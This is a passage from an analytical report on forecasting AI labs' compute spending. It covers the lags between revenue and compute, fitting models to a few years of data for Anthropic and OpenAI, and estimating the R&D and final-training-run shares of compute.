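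Those errors can be very large. *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (Phillips, 2026) reports a podcast interview in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in monthly or weekly growth compound into very different outcomes within one to two years. For example, 18 months of growth at 10% a month multiplies revenue by 5.6, while 15% a month multiplies it by 12.4. Rao also said that a lab that buys too much compute goes out of business, and one that buys too little can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier.

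Anthropic's commitments give some support to the idea that it orders compute based on the revenue it expects. Its payments due in the twelve months after September 2026 come to about $70 billion, twice its revenue in the previous twelve months. According to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*, revenue would total $200 billion over the next four quarters if it kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47%, although Digitec expects growth to slow. The $70 billion would be about a third of that total. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* describes the risk that demand is close to saturation, in which case Anthropic would still owe the money. A stricter test would compare each order with Anthropic's revenue forecast at the time.

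Timing can't explain the whole rise in revenue per compute dollar. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving customers and earned $1.16 billion. At that ratio, the $16.29 billion it earned in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $14.3 billion to serve, more than its entire compute bill of $8.95 billion. The actual serving cost was $2.38 billion, so Anthropic must have earned much more from each dollar of serving compute, whether through efficiency, prices or fuller use of its chips. A forecaster who attributes the rise only to timing will expect too much of it to reverse when new capacity arrives.

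In the third quarter the ratio moved the other way, falling to about $1.70, because revenue grew by 47% while the compute bill grew by 78%. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5 billion of the bill was for short-term capacity. The remaining $4.9 billion was less than the whole bill for the second quarter, so Anthropic must already have been using short-term capacity then, unless it later gave up some long-term capacity.

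### Why larger orders take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that every tenfold increase in the scale of a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. At each scale, a different task becomes the main constraint.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
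| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Epoch AI's argument depends on construction times and on investors, whom it expected to fund one increase in scale, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times would therefore delay every later decision. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's past growth pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster (a linked group of AI chips) around 2030, but that longer lead times would push this back to about 2035.

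The main evidence against fixed lead times is that builders can sometimes shorten them. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was typical for a project of that size. Epoch AI also considered it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months rather than eight, and both figures are below its headline figure of a year. The table is therefore better evidence that lead times grow with scale than of how fast they grow.

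Spending did not slow in the following year. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend about three times as much in 2026. The two labs do not appear to have waited for results the way Epoch AI expected. Anthropic signed most of its commitments before the capacity from earlier ones had arrived, and it rented data centres that SpaceX had already built. The lead time for those sites began when SpaceX decided to build them, so Anthropic's own lag was much shorter. This is consistent with the longer lead times at the bottom of the table, which few projects have yet tested.

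### Converting annual totals into a rate at a date

To measure a lag, a forecaster needs to know how fast a lab was spending at a particular time, but press reports often give only totals for calendar years. Epoch AI had this problem with Anthropic's cloud spending. The Information reported totals of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025, but neither is the rate of spending at the end of 2024.

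If spending grows by a constant percentage, the two totals are enough to calculate the rate. Call the first year's total A, the second year's B, and the annual rate of spending at the boundary between them R. Under constant growth, spending multiplies by B/A every twelve months, so the rate at the start of the first year was R × A/B. The formula used earlier for revenue says that a year's total is (E − S) / ln(E/S), where S and E are the rates at the start and end. Putting in R × A/B for S and R for E, and solving for R, gives:

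R = A × B × ln(B/A) / (B − A)

For Anthropic, A is $2.5 billion and B is $6.8 billion, so the formula A × B × ln(B/A) / (B − A) gives about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. For OpenAI, it gives about $10.2 billion a year at the same date.

Smooth growth is an assumption, and Epoch AI found that other growth shapes put Anthropic's rate anywhere between $2.5 billion and $5 billion a year. Two paths made of straight lines reach these limits. All three paths in the table produce the same annual totals, and the rates are in billions of dollars a year.

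| Path of spending | Start of 2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in 2024, then a steep straight rise | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| Constant percentage growth | 1.5 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Straight rise from zero in 2024, then a slower one | 0 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

A forecaster can't tell from the annual totals which path is right, so they have to use other evidence or carry the whole range forward. Epoch AI's model assumes that growth probably sped up during 2025 and allows for errors of 20% in the reported totals. Its median estimate for the end of 2024 is $3.58 billion a year, with a 90% range from about $2.7 billion to $4.5 billion. Anthropic's later accounts are closer to that median than to the smooth-growth figure. The compute bill for the first quarter of 2025 works out to about $3.8 billion a year, and spending was rising, so the rate at the end of 2024 was probably lower.

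Converting to annualized rates also prevents an accidental lag. If spending grows steadily at Anthropic's pace, its annualized rate equals the year's total in mid-July. Comparing the total compute bill for 2025 with the revenue run rate in December therefore shifts one series by about five and a half months. Quarterly expense and quarterly revenue are the best pair where both exist. Otherwise, the forecaster should convert both series to annualized rates at the same date before applying a lag.

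### Setting the lag before looking at the fit

It is tempting to try several lags and keep the one that matches past data best. With a short series this is unreliable, and the forecaster should first choose a lag for reasons that don't depend on the match:

1. Write down how the indicator leads to spending. An order turns into expense when capacity arrives, for example, while a surge in demand may lead a lab to rent chips at short notice.
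2. Take the duration from contracts, company statements or suppliers' accounts, and keep it as a range.
3. Split the bill if parts of it follow different routes. Anthropic's short-term capacity, for example, needs a much shorter lag than its multi-year contracts.
4. Record the choice before fitting anything. Afterwards, test other lags within the range and report all the results, including the poor ones.

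Anthropic's figures show what can go wrong without these steps. Its compute bill was $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and its revenue in the next quarter was $1.38 billion. In the third quarter the bill was about $2.1 billion, and the next quarter's revenue was about $2.0 billion. At the end of 2025, an analyst with these figures might have concluded that Anthropic spends on compute what it will earn one quarter later. That rule implied a compute bill of $4.7 billion for the fourth quarter and $11.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026, but the actual bills were about $2.9 billion and $3.4 billion.

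A statistical search for the lag gives a different answer, which is no more certain. It shifts the logarithms of Anthropic's revenue and compute bill against each other by up to two quarters in either direction and measures their correlation, which is 1 when two series move together perfectly. The correlation is at least 0.97 at all five lags because both series rose in every quarter. Almost any two fast-growing series would show similarly high correlations at every lag.

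The correlation is highest, at 0.999, when compute spending follows revenue by one quarter. In the rule that seemed to work in 2025, spending came before revenue. The one-quarter lag still fits best after comparing quarterly growth rates instead of levels to remove the shared upward trend, but that comparison uses only five pairs of numbers. The pattern may be partly real, since Anthropic says it buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity. But it can't apply to contracts signed 12–18 months earlier, because their size could not have depended on last quarter's revenue.

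Trying more lags makes a false match more likely. Suppose two unrelated series have a 5% chance of passing a statistical test at any one lag. An analyst who tries every lag from four quarters before to four quarters after makes nine attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The true figure is probably lower, because the attempts reuse the same data and so are not fully independent. Longer lags also leave fewer pairs to compare. With seven quarters of data, a four-quarter lag leaves three pairs, and three points often lie close to a line by chance.

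## Fitting a model to a few data points

After choosing an indicator and a lag, a forecaster needs a rule that turns the indicator into an estimate of compute spending. Anthropic's accounts give both revenue and compute spending for only three full years, 2023 to 2025, and several very different rules can fit three points closely. A rule's assumptions about how a lab decides what to spend therefore matter at least as much as how well the rule fits.

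### Four models

In the formulas below, C is a lab's compute bill for a period and R is its revenue for the same period. The simplest model is a fixed ratio:

C = kR

Here k is the number of dollars the lab spends on compute for each dollar of revenue, and the model holds it constant from year to year. The model is appealing largely because one year of data is enough to estimate k.

The second model is constant growth:

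C(t) = C(0) × Gᵗ

C(0) is the compute bill in the starting year, t is the number of years since then, and G is the growth factor, so G = 3 means that spending triples every year. The formula doesn't include revenue, so it would suit a lab that follows a technical plan, such as giving each generation of models several times more compute than the last, and trusts investors to fund whatever revenue doesn't cover.

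The third model is log-linear, meaning that it draws a straight line between the logarithms of the two quantities:

ln C(t) = a + b ln R(t − L) + e(t)

L is the lag, a sets the level of spending, and e(t) is the error, which covers everything the model doesn't explain in period t. The slope b is the elasticity, or the percentage change in compute spending that goes with a 1% change in revenue. If b is 1 and there is no lag, the model becomes a fixed ratio of compute spending to revenue. If b is 0.5, a lab whose revenue quadruples only doubles its compute spending.

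L can also be negative, if a lab buys compute based on the revenue it expects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described his company's decision this way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports his remark that a lab goes bankrupt if it plans for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold. In the model, e(t) includes such a lab's forecasting mistakes.

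The fourth is a cash identity:

C = R + F − O − ΔM

F is net financing, or new money from investors and lenders minus repayments. O is all other costs, and ΔM is the rise in the lab's cash and short-term investments. This accounting identity holds for any lab if every term measures cash over the same period. Forecasting with it requires an assumption about the lab's behaviour, most often that it spends what it raises (ΔM = 0).

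That assumption would have failed badly for Anthropic in 2023. Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round* lists a $450 million round that year, $2 billion from Google and $4 billion from Amazon, which Amazon paid in two parts. Adding revenue gives about $6.5 billion, 15 times the year's compute bill of $433 million.

The identity is more useful for setting an upper limit on spending. By mid-2026 Anthropic had used up $9.4 billion of the money it had raised since its founding, and it had earned about $21.3 billion in revenue since the start of 2023. It therefore can't have spent much more than $30.7 billion in total, including compute. Its compute bills for the same period add up to about $19.2 billion, or 62% of that limit. An outsider who knew only the cash balance, the funding total and the revenue could have ruled out any compute estimate above $31 billion, but would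 have needed to know the other costs to narrow the estimate further.

Those other costs are easy to get wrong because income statements include expenses that use no cash. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, although the company recorded an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Share-based pay and a pledge to match donations explain part of the difference. A forecaster who took cash flow from the cash flow statement and the other costs from the income statement would have put compute at about $10.9 billion, but it was $18.8 billion.

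Borrowed money belongs in F only if Anthropic is the borrower. Hindustan Times describes a company that raised $35 billion of debt to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. None of that money belongs in F, because Anthropic never receives it, but the rent Anthropic pays belongs in C. Cash that Amazon lends to Anthropic in exchange for convertible notes does belong in F.

### Three years of Anthropic's accounts

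The table gives the annual figures in millions of dollars. They come from Anthropic's prospectus, except for the 2024 compute bill, which is an estimate. Business Standard describes the 2025 bill of $7.33 billion as a threefold increase on 2024, which implies about $2.44 billion for 2024. Since "threefold" could be rounded from anything between 2.5 and 3.5, the true number may lie between $2.1 billion and $2.9 billion. The Information's figure for Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 is similar, at $2.5 billion.

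| Year | Revenue | Compute bill | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 433 | $10.60 |
| 2024 | 386 | about 2,440 | about $6.30 |
| 2025 | 4,585 | 7,330 | $1.60 |

The ratio in the last column fell by 85% in two years, which is a problem for a model that assumes it is fixed. The value of k depends almost entirely on how the forecaster averages. Minimising the errors in dollars gives k = 1.63, because the 2025 figures are so much larger than the others that they determine the result. Minimising the errors in percentages weights each year equally and gives k = 4.74.

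Splitting the compute bill into parts doesn't fix the model. The cost of serving customers should follow revenue more closely than the other parts do, but reported margins suggest that its ratio to revenue fell sharply from 2024 to 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reports a gross margin of minus 94% on paying users in 2024, meaning that Anthropic spent $1.94 on servers for each dollar those users paid. For 2025, Epoch AI uses a reported margin of 40%, or a cost of 60 cents per dollar.

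For constant growth, the end points give:

G = (7,330 / 433)^(1/2) = 16.9^(1/2) = 4.11

The compute bill grew by a factor of 4.1 a year on average, but growth slowed from a factor of 5.6 in 2024 to 3.0 in 2025.

For the log-linear model with no lag, the elasticity is the growth in compute divided by the growth in revenue, both in logarithms:

b = ln(7,330 / 433) / ln(4,585 / 41) = 2.83 / 4.72 = 0.60

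Either end point can be used to calculate the constant a. Using 2023, a is ln 433 − 0.60 × ln 41, or about 3.84, so the fitted rule is C = 46.7 × R^0.60, with both amounts in millions of dollars. Under this rule, when revenue rises tenfold, compute spending rises fourfold, and compute spending per dollar of revenue falls by 60%.

The next table compares the models' values with the actual bills, in billions of dollars. The last two models match 2023 and 2025 exactly because their coefficients come from those years, so only 2024 tests them.

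| Model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio, k = 1.63 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 7.5 |
| Fixed ratio, k = 4.74 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 21.7 |
| Constant growth, G = 4.11 | 0.43 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| Log-linear, b = 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Actual | 0.43 | about 2.4 | 7.3 |

Both models are too low for 2024, by about 27% and 32%. The errors are similar because Anthropic's revenue grew at a fairly steady rate, 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. A model based on revenue and a model based on the date give the same estimate when revenue grows at a constant rate, and differ only when that rate changes. If revenue had only doubled in 2026, the log-linear rule would have given a compute bill of $11.1 billion for that year, and constant growth would have given $30.2 billion. The three years of data don't show which model is more reliable.

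The elasticity is also less stable than it looks. Between 2023 and 2024 it was about 0.77, and between 2024 and 2025 about 0.44. The lag changes it too:

| Lag | Pairs of figures | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute follows last year's revenue | 2 | 0.49 |
| Compute moves with the same year's revenue | 3 | 0.60 |
| Compute anticipates next year's revenue | 2 | 0.70 |

The first and third rows fit perfectly, but a straight line through two points always does.

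The least-squares line for the same-year fit, which minimises the sum of squared errors over all three points, has a slope of 0.597 and explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. But the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.6 to 1.8. A slope of −0.6 would mean that Anthropic cuts its compute spending when revenue rises, and a slope of 1.8 that compute grows far faster than revenue. The interval is this wide because fitting a line's two coefficients to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter around it. The equivalent interval for constant growth runs from a 59% fall each year to a 42-fold rise.

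The figures are strong evidence against a fixed ratio, since no plausible error in the accounts could turn $10.60 into $1.60, but they give little support to any particular alternative.

### Ways to be fooled

The shared upward trends that made it hard to find Anthropic's lag also make unrelated series correlate. In logarithms, the correlation between Anthropic's revenue and its compute bill over the three years is 0.988. Replacing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's power capacity gives a slightly higher correlation, 0.992. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, according to the documentation for Epoch AI's estimates of who uses AI chips, and Epoch AI reports that the figure tripled again in 2025. Any series that triples every year would correlate about as strongly with Anthropic's compute bill, and so would the calendar year. With only three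 points, random noise produces a correlation as strong as 0.988, positive or negative, about one time in ten.

The second trap is error in the indicator. Random errors in revenue make it look more variable than it is, so the same movement in compute seems to go with larger movements in revenue, and the estimated elasticity moves towards zero. The standard formula is:

estimated b ≈ true b × V / (V + E)

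V is the variance of the true indicator, in logarithms, and E is the variance of the errors. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For Anthropic's quarterly revenue from the start of 2025 to September 2026, V is about 2.0. If a forecaster had only press estimates with a typical error of 20%, E would be about 0.04. A true elasticity of 0.60 would then be estimated as 0.59, a negligible difference.

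This result depends on the errors being random. Techzine puts Anthropic's revenue at about $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion by the end of 2024. Both are roughly two and a half times the filed figures, and the second is probably a run rate. Pairing the $100 million with the filed revenue for 2025 gives an elasticity of 0.74 instead of 0.60, because the error inflates only the earlier year. But using press figures for both 2023 and 2024 gives an elasticity of 0.75 between those years, almost the same as the 0.77 from the accounts. An error that multiplies every year's revenue by the same factor changes only the constant a, so consistency between years matters more for the elasticity than accuracy in any one of them.

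Incomplete compute figures distort the fit in a similar way. The Amazon bills that Zitron obtained exclude spending with Google. Scaled up from nine months to a year, they come to about $3.5 billion for 2025. Comparing that with the full compute bill for 2023 would lower the estimated elasticity from 0.60 to 0.45.

The third trap is that revenue and compute affect each other. Suppose a 10% rise in revenue leads a lab to raise its compute bill by 4%, a 10% rise in compute raises revenue by 5%, and surprises in demand and in the supply of chips are equally large. A regression of compute on revenue would then give an elasticity of 0.72 instead of the true 0.4, however much data it used, because it adds some of the effect of compute on revenue to the effect of revenue on compute. If nearly all the surprises came from the supply of chips, the estimate would be about 2.

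A forecaster who wants next year's compute bill can use the 0.72 as long as the mixture of surprises stays the same. Predicting what the lab would do if a price war cut its revenue in half requires the 0.4, which can't be estimated from past data on the two series alone. Contracts help a little. Capacity that arrives this quarter under an order from 15 months ago can't be a response to this quarter's demand, so a forecaster can use its arrival to estimate how compute affects revenue. The effect of revenue on compute is harder to isolate, because an outsider has to find a change in demand that had nothing to do with the lab's compute.

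Leaked figures also change after a forecaster has used them. In early November 2025, The Decoder, citing The Information, gave Anthropic's expected revenue for the year as $4.7 billion and its expected gross margin as 50%, which implies serving costs of $2.35 billion. By December, Epoch AI was using $4.5 billion and 40%. Expected revenue had fallen by 4% in a month, while the implied serving cost had risen by 15%, to $2.7 billion. Adding the $4.1 billion that The Information reported for training gives a compute bill of $6.8 billion, but the filing later gave $7.33 billion, which is 8% higher. None of these revisions is large, but revisions distort growth rates most over short periods. Replacing $6.8 billion with $7.33 billion changes the growth from 2024 to 2025 from 2.8 times to 3.0 times. Forecasters who keep a dated copy of each figure can check later whether a forecast failed because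 of the model or the data.

### A longer series for OpenAI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assembled a series that covers eight years. It estimates OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025. For the spending they combined Epoch AI's data with OpenAI's Form 990s, the returns that US tax-exempt organisations file every year. (OpenAI began as a nonprofit.)

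Epoch AI's data separate R&D compute from inference, but for 2018 and 2022 Whitfill and colleagues assumed that inference cost nothing. That assumption is reasonable for 2018. But by 2022 OpenAI was already selling access to its models, and it launched ChatGPT that November, so the estimate for that year is probably somewhat high.

They then converted the dollars into FLOP:

FLOP = (dollars / price of a chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

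The first term gives the hours of chip time, and 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Whitfill and colleagues write that the conversion involves guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. The assumed price alone can change the result severalfold. Techzine used cloud companies' list price of $12.29 an hour for an H100 to calculate that $3.5 billion would buy about 285 million hours. If a lab negotiated a price of $3 an hour, the same money would buy about four times as many.

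On a logarithmic chart, the resulting series is close to a straight line, so OpenAI's R&D compute grew at a roughly constant rate over the period. This gives some support to the constant-growth model, though the data are for a different lab and in different units. Growth in FLOP combines growth in spending with growth in the number of operations each dollar buys. If spending doubles while each dollar buys 40% more operations, FLOP grow 2.8 times. Fitting this series to revenue and treating the slope as the elasticity of spending would therefore overestimate that elasticity. The series appears only in charts, so a forecaster who wants the underlying spending has to reconstruct it from the tax returns and Epoch AI's data.

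The series was meant to forecast AI capabilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon also grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate as OpenAI's R&D compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

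On its own, this would have the same problem as before, because two quantities can rise together without one driving the other. Whitfill and colleagues offer two further reasons to think that compute drives time horizon. The first is a theoretical model in which compute limits both training and the discovery of better algorithms. The second is a test that varies compute while holding the date fixed. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are families of models of different sizes that share the same training methods, so differences within a family can't come from better algorithms. Across 30 data points, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same slope for each family and benchmark. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider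 the result decisive, because the test covered only two families and the line flattened a little at the top.

Two models can fit past data about equally well and still give very different forecasts. A curve that allows for the flattening explained 97% of the variation, hardly more than the straight line. But when combined with OpenAI's own spending projections, the curve implied that the slowdown in compute growth would delay the arrival of a one-week time horizon by seven years, compared with two years under the straight line.

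### Getting more from short series

Comparing growth rates instead of levels, as in the search for a lag, removes the shared trend. Subtracting one period's log-linear equation from the next removes the constant a. Adding a constant g for growth that has nothing to do with revenue gives:

Δln C(t) = g + b Δln R(t − L) + error

Δ means the change from the previous period. If compute really responds to revenue, it should grow faster than usual when revenue does.

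Anthropic's annual figures give a nonsensical fitted elasticity of −2.7, because revenue growth sped up between 2024 and 2025 while compute growth slowed down. In the quarterly figures from early 2025 to September 2026, the levels of revenue and compute have a correlation of at least 0.97, but their growth rates in the same quarter have a correlation of about −0.4, based on six pairs. The quarterly figures therefore give no support, beyond the shared trend, for predicting compute from revenue in the same quarter. They don't show that revenue is irrelevant, because buying capacity more than a year ahead would produce this pattern even if revenue strongly influenced Anthropic's orders.

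Errors in the data matter far more when the model uses growth rates. The variance of Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth is only about 0.05, compared with 2.0 for the level. A growth rate also contains the errors of two quarters, so the error variance doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. With the same 20% error in press estimates as before, an elasticity of 0.60 would shrink to about 0.23, whereas in levels it barely changed. Growth rates are therefore a good check only when the data come from accounts rather than leaks.

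Another remedy is to borrow information from other labs. At one extreme, a forecaster fits each lab separately and gets intervals as wide as Anthropic's. At the other, a forecaster treats all labs as one, which ignores real differences between them. Partial pooling gives each lab an estimate between its own figure and the average for the group:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = T² / (T² + S²)

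T is how much labs truly differ from one another, and S is the uncertainty in the lab's own estimate. The estimate for a lab with a long, clean record stays close to its own figure, while the estimate for a lab with three data points moves towards the group average.

Anthropic's compute bill grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2023 to 2025, and OpenAI's reported cloud spending grew by a factor of 2.4 from 2024 to 2025. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.41 and 0.87. If T is 0.3, S is 0.4, and OpenAI stands in for the rest of the group, then w is 0.36 and the pooled growth for Anthropic is 0.36 × 1.41 + 0.64 × 0.87 = 1.07, or a factor of 2.9 a year. Two labs are too few to measure T, so the forecaster has to choose it and should show the results for other values.

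Pooling can also apply to only one coefficient. The regression by Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own constant but fitted one shared slope. For spending, each lab would have its own a and all labs would share b. This suits labs that keep their books differently. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $1.30 per dollar of revenue in 2025, based on accounts summarised by Cape Fear Advisors, compared with $1.60 of compute per dollar of revenue at Anthropic. Part of that difference comes from coverage and from how each lab books cloud sales, and separate constants will account for that part if those practices stay the same.

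Prior ranges, which are limits a forecaster sets from other evidence before looking at the data, help even more when there are only three points. They are most useful for the quantity that is hardest to estimate from the data, which here is the scatter around the line. Suppose a forecaster has reason to think that a lab's annual compute bill typically lies within about 30% of a well-chosen trend. Fixing the scatter at that level narrows the 95% interval for Anthropic's elasticity from between −0.6 and 1.8 to between 0.42 and 0.77. All the extra precision comes from the assumption. If the scatter is larger, or the true relationship is not log-linear, the narrow interval is wrong.

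A prior also has to describe the quantity being forecast, which here is spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, but part of that growth came from better hardware. OpenAI's spending could therefore have grown more slowly, as the reported 2.4 times suggests, so the estimate doesn't confirm Anthropic's 4.1.

When several inputs are uncertain, a forecaster can follow the procedure in Epoch AI's documentation, which is to give each input a distribution instead of a single value, calculate the result for many random draws, and report the median with the range that contains the middle 90% of results. For example, a forecaster might expect revenue of $50 billion, give or take a factor of 1.3, and compute spending of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, give or take a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, the result is $30 billion, give or take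 a factor of about 1.6. Multiplying the two factors would give 1.95, which is too wide because both inputs will rarely be at their extremes in the same direction.

A forecast should be published with a prediction interval, which covers where the next figure is likely to fall. This is always wider than a confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty in the fitted line and not the scatter of real figures around it. Assuming constant growth, the least-squares line through Anthropic's three years gives $33.5 billion for 2026. The 95% prediction interval runs from $84 million to $13 trillion if the scatter is estimated from those three points alone, and from $11 billion to $98 billion if the scatter is assumed to be 30%. Anthropic's actual bill was already within the narrower range by September.

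Few published estimates show intervals like these, partly because the intervals look useless. Whitfill and colleagues did report one for the yearly improvement in AI algorithms, a by-product of their model. Their central estimate of 3.5 times a year closely matched earlier research, but the 95% interval ran from about 2 to 37 times. Without the interval, readers would think the question was nearly settled.

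## From a lab's compute bill to the cost of one training run

A forecast of a lab's whole compute bill still has to be narrowed to a single training run, which takes three more multiplications:

cost of the largest run = C × r × f × m

The cost of a lab's largest training run is C × r × f × m, where C is the lab's compute bill, r is the share of that bill that goes to R&D, f is the share of R&D compute that goes to final training runs, and m is the largest run's share of those final runs. For example, a hypothetical lab with a $10 billion compute bill, r = 60%, f = 25% and m = 53% would spend about $0.8 billion on its largest run.

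There is less evidence for each successive factor. Financial accounts and press reports give some idea of r for several labs. Epoch AI has estimated f for three companies, and forecasters have to infer m from what is known about individual models.

### The share that goes to R&D

The table puts the available figures side by side, in billions of dollars.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | All compute | Share |
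|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (press reports) | 4.1 | 6.8 | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 (filing) | 1.20, with internal use | 2.33 | 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (filing) | 5.93, with internal use | 8.95 | 66% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 0.142 | 0.180 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.183 | 0.192 | 95% |

The OpenAI row comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research cost was amortised over "multiple years", so the $1 billion is only part of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year. Epoch AI guessed a two-year schedule, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion. A three-year schedule would make it $3 billion and raise R&D compute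 to $6 billion. The figures for the last quarter are projections because the documents predate the end of the year.

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI counted the $4.1 billion that The Information reported for training as R&D compute, alongside $2.7 billion for inference. The total was about 7% too low. The two filing rows show Tom's Hardware's estimate of what was left after serving customers and providing free access to Claude. The estimate uses the highest possible cost for free access, $640 million in the first half of 2026. If free access cost nothing, the remainder would rise from $5.93 billion (66% of the bill) to $6.57 billion (73%). The remainder also includes internal use of Claude, so R&D compute could be well below 66%.

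The press split and the filing are roughly consistent, with R&D taking somewhat more than half of Anthropic's compute. In the filing, the part of the compute bill not spent on serving customers rose from 52% to 66% in a year, because the cost of serving customers grew more slowly than the total. The sources therefore don't support assuming a constant R&D share.

The share probably fell again in the third quarter of 2026, because much of the short-term capacity that Anthropic rented that quarter presumably served customers. If so, applying the first half's 66% to that quarter would overestimate R&D compute.

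The two Chinese labs have much higher R&D shares because they serve few customers for the amount of research they do. Z.ai, for example, spent about $9 million on inference in six months. These shares are a poor guide to a lab with billions in sales, but the two labs' accounts are more useful for the next step.

### The share that goes to final runs

The main evidence on f comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). It compares what MiniMax and Z.ai reported spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. It also includes Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

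| Company | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

A lab trains a model some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared a year of each lab's spending with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they used spending from October 2024 to September 2025 and releases from January to December 2025. For Z.ai, they used spending from July 2024 to June 2025 and releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

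They took most models' training compute from Epoch AI's database, in FLOP, and converted it into dollars by reversing the formula that Whitfill and colleagues applied to OpenAI:

cost = FLOP / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives the number of chip-hours the run needed. The chip is the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15–35% for the main part of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, has lower utilisation because the model spends much of its time generating answers.

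To carry these uncertainties into the result, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each draw used a single price and a single utilisation for each type of training, and applied them to every model. They reasoned that prices and typical utilisation depend more on the market and the period than on the model. Sharing the values widens the final range, because with separate draws for each model, some costs would be too high and others too low, and the errors would partly cancel in the total.

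The study gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric mean of the appendix range is about a third of that of the main-text range, so using the appendix range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive. The choice matters little for models that had only a short reinforcement learning phase, but it could change f considerably for newer models with much longer phases.

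MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute in 2025. The cost of Hailuo 02 is also among the least certain figures in the study, with a median of $18 million and a 90% range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a range from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu point out that 12.2% is too low for the other models, because they removed Hailuo from the final runs but not from the R&D total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the R&D compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

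The totals for R&D compute need checking too. Denain and Wu give $141 million for MiniMax over twelve months, but Epoch AI's breakdown of the same prospectus gives $142 million for the last nine of those months alone. Either MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024, or the two figures count different things or cover different periods. If the $141 million covers only nine months, adding another quarter at two-thirds of the 2025 rate would lower MiniMax's share to about 18%. Z.ai's total includes only fees to outside computing suppliers. It omits any research on Z.ai's own machines, so the true share may be below 12.3%.

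OpenAI's 9.6% depends on the guess about amortisation. With a three-year schedule it would be 8%.

These are shares of spending. Final runs' shares of FLOP would be higher, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, which leave chips idle. If final runs take 12% of the money and run at 30% utilisation, while everything else runs at 15%, final runs perform 21% of the operations. Multiplying a lab's total FLOP by a share measured in dollars would therefore underestimate the FLOP used in final runs.

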